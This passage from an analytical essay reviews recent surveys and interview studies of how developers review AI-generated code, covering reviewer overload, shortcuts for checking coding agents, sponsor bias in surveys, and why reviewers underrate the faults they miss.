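For the largest of these studies, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large multinational software company. They don't name the company, but three of the paper's four authors work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. They chose most of the interviewees for their heavy review loads, and emailed the survey to 28,130 randomly chosen people who had recently commented in the company's code repositories. Only 9% gave usable answers, and people who were unhappy with code review may have been more likely to reply.

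Of the respondents, 62% agreed that keeping up with the volume and pace of code to review had been difficult over the past six weeks, while 18% disagreed. Compared with the time before authors used AI, 56% said keeping up had become harder and 22% said easier. Other questions covered how often particular problems came up.

| Problem | At least half the time | More often since AI | Less often since AI |
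|---|---|---|---|
| Pull request too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Review less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| Description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Code looked right but was wrong in a subtle way | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| Author couldn't explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

Several interviewees complained that authors no longer took responsibility for their code. One said that when he asked authors about a choice in the code, they told him the AI had made it and they had left it that way. Another used to check a change less closely if its author usually wrote working code, but now checks every pull request as closely as an intern's. Each review then takes longer, even if the code is no worse.

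Respondents to the wider survey were less critical of code authors than the interviewees were. In the survey, 31% said that authors ignored their comments less often than before, while 24% said it happened more often. Responses about repeated mistakes followed the same pattern. Newman and colleagues suggest that heavy review loads and old code may explain why the interviewees had a worse experience.

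The question about subtly wrong code is flawed because reviewers can only report the faults they noticed. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that would have caused a new problem in how people view mail "99% of the time". The team realised this only after the code was checked in. If nobody had realised, the reviewer would have had no fault to report. The figure could therefore rise because code got worse or because reviewers got better at spotting faults.

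Some answers suggest a lack of effort. Review left 56% of respondents more mentally drained than before, and 53% had less patience and focus for it. One interviewee said, "I no longer had patience to sit and read line by line." More time might not make that person check more carefully, although having less to review might have prevented the fatigue.

### AI review and keeping up

If reading time is the main limit, AI review should make it easier to keep up. Newman and colleagues looked at whether, and how often, respondents had used AI to review code or seen AI-generated comments on pull requests. None of these measures was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't (r = 0.16, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one).

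This doesn't show that AI review is unhelpful, because people with longer queues have more reason to use it. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that he could spend eight hours a day on reviews alone. The invented figures below show how a useful tool could look harmful. In them, half of 1,000 reviewers have long queues, and AI review lowers the share who struggle by ten percentage points for long and short queues alike.

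| Queue | AI users | Users who struggle | Non-users | Non-users who struggle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 480 | 80% | 20 | 90% |
| Short | 340 | 40% | 160 | 50% |
| All reviewers | 820 | 63% | 180 | 54% |

Overall, users struggle more than non-users, but only because more of them have long queues. To find out whether the tool helps, the company would have to give it to randomly chosen teams first and compare them with teams still waiting for it.

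Non-users at this company were also exposed to AI review, since 93% of all respondents had seen a review bot comment on pull requests they were reviewing. The bot may have helped everyone a little, which a comparison between users and non-users can't show. The researchers also measured how hard people found it to keep up, not how many faults they caught.

Among respondents, 78% said AI review had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had improved their speed. Keeping up could still get harder if authors' output grows faster than review speed. And 46% said that at least half the time they relied on AI, they worried afterward that they hadn't looked closely enough themselves.

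### The remedies reviewers prefer

Newman and colleagues also asked which changes to how teams and companies work had helped most, and let respondents choose two.

| Strategy | Had used it or seen it used | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
| Document unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
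| Managers encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% |
| Require changes to be ready before review | 41% | 15% |
| Assign more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| Provide training or knowledge-sharing sessions | 12% | 10% |

On a separate list of ways to use AI in review, the favourite was having authors run an AI review before asking for a human one.

More hours would most directly address a shortage of reading time, and training a shortage of judgment, but both remedies are near the bottom of the table. Reviewers preferred changes that could help with both shortages. For example, if whoever wrote the /safedir function had stated that it must reject files in neighbouring folders, a reviewer would have known sooner what to test, and one who hadn't thought of neighbouring folders would have learned that they mattered.

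The two favourites also move work from reviewers to authors, so reviewers would probably like them even if they caught no more faults. Newman and colleagues point out that a strategy people call helpful hasn't necessarily been shown to work.

### The LeadDev survey

A smaller survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, seems to show limits on both how much people can read and how well they can judge. Of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones (reported in Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*, VentureBeat).

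CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, paid for the survey. It benefits if companies believe their reviewers are overloaded and unsure of what they are reading. The answers could still be accurate, but a sponsor's interests can influence the choice of questions.

The question about bottlenecks could hardly have revealed poor judgment, because a reviewer who quickly approves faulty code doesn't slow delivery. Sonar (2026), another company that sells code-checking tools, found a "verification bottleneck" in its survey of over 1,100 developers, and the same caution applies to that phrase.

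The confidence question comes closer to measuring judgment, but a reviewer may lack confidence because she had ten minutes for a change that needed an hour. To separate lack of time from lack of judgment, the survey would have needed a question about whether she expected to understand the code if she had the hour.

More detailed answers show that a completed review can be shallow. Although 82% of respondents said that developers manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it, 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail. Another 11% mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Either kind of review could miss the flaw in the /safedir check, where the intent is sound and the tests pass. Only 18% said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system. More time would help reviewers get that context if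 it is written down, but not if only a colleague knows it.

### Shortcuts for checking agents

Interviews can show how people decide that they have checked enough. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so the agents were much weaker than today's. Participants gave the agents fairly small tasks and rarely watched them work.

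They relied on four shortcuts when reviewing the results:

- They judged the agent's work by its plan.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations or its summary of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject.

The first two can fail without any warning. Agents often drop planned steps, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found, and silent defects pass the tests.

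Reviewers show the limits of their judgment most clearly when they trust an agent on an unfamiliar subject. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," he said. He was still poorly placed to recognise a mistake that a Go programmer would spot.

Other participants said they were short of time. When an agent fixes one mistake, it may change other parts of the code, so they felt they had to review all of it again. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That may be fair, but some of the developers also said they had never bothered to learn the settings that limit what an agent can do. With 17 participants, the study can show that all three causes occur, but not how common each is.

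### Fifty-page reports

Experts outside software describe a similar imbalance. *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, by Tate and Yang of Victoria University of Wellington, draws on an industry panel they held for business students. They write that someone with little knowledge of a subject can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then spends hours correcting. They estimate that the reviewer's share of the work on a report has risen from about 20% to over 80%.

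At 400 words a page and an average adult's reading speed, an expert would need about 84 minutes to read such a report, roughly three to six times as long as it takes to generate. That doesn't include checking any facts. Tate and Yang say reviewers sometimes have to "let it go" because they can't cope with the volume.

They also warn that overworked experts may resign and leave the job to junior colleagues who are more willing to trust AI. The lack of time would then lead to poorer judgment. This is a comment piece, not a survey, so it doesn't show how often either happens.

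### The faults reviewers don't know they missed

People notice a queue of unread changes but not the errors they miss in the ones they read. Suppose a reviewer is responsible for 100 changes, ten of them faulty. She reads 60 at random and recognises half of the faults in them.

| | Number | Does she know? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes she didn't read | 40 | Yes |
| Faults she caught | 3 | Yes |
| Faults she read and missed | 3 | No |
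| Faults in changes she didn't read | 4 | No |

Suppose a reviewer has read 60 of 100 changes and caught three faults. If asked what holds her back, she will probably mention the 40 unread changes, because as far as she knows, her judgment is fine. But reading those 40 with the same judgment would catch only two more faults, while perfect judgment on the 60 she read would catch three more, so her judgment limits her slightly more than the volume does.

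Laboratory results suggest that real reviewers make this mistake. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers were confident about most of the silent defects they failed to repair, and seeing their first-round results hardly lowered their confidence in the second round. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure.

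Reviewers may also misjudge how strict they are. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners about what they do when they are unsure of part of a change and can't check it in time. For a human-written change, 19.4% said they would usually block approval, compared with 43.9% for an AI-written one. But in the same paper's experiment with 385 developers, labelling code as human-written or AI-written had no clear effect on whether people accepted it. They accepted more incorrect code when it was more complex. The experiment used single code revisions instead of whole pull requests, so it doesn't directly contradict the survey, but it is a reason not to assume reviewers are as cautious as they say.

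Complaints about volume may be accurate. At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests grew much faster than the number of reviewers, so reviewers there would have been right to complain. The bias means only that we can't infer good judgment from how rarely reviewers mention bad judgment. Low effort may be even harder to detect by asking reviewers, since they can more easily blame a long queue or a careless author than admit to approving code they didn't read.

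Reports of feeling overloaded also don't show how much goes unread. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed blog posts, articles and Reddit threads and found that practitioners disagree sharply about whether review has become the bottleneck. It also examined public GitHub projects, where the share of merged agent-written pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones.

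Researchers could get better evidence by asking reviewers in a survey how they checked specific changes in which they missed faults, then comparing the answers with the review tool's logs. But many companies have no list of missed faults. In the LeadDev survey, only 22% of respondents said their organisation tracks defects that reach production.
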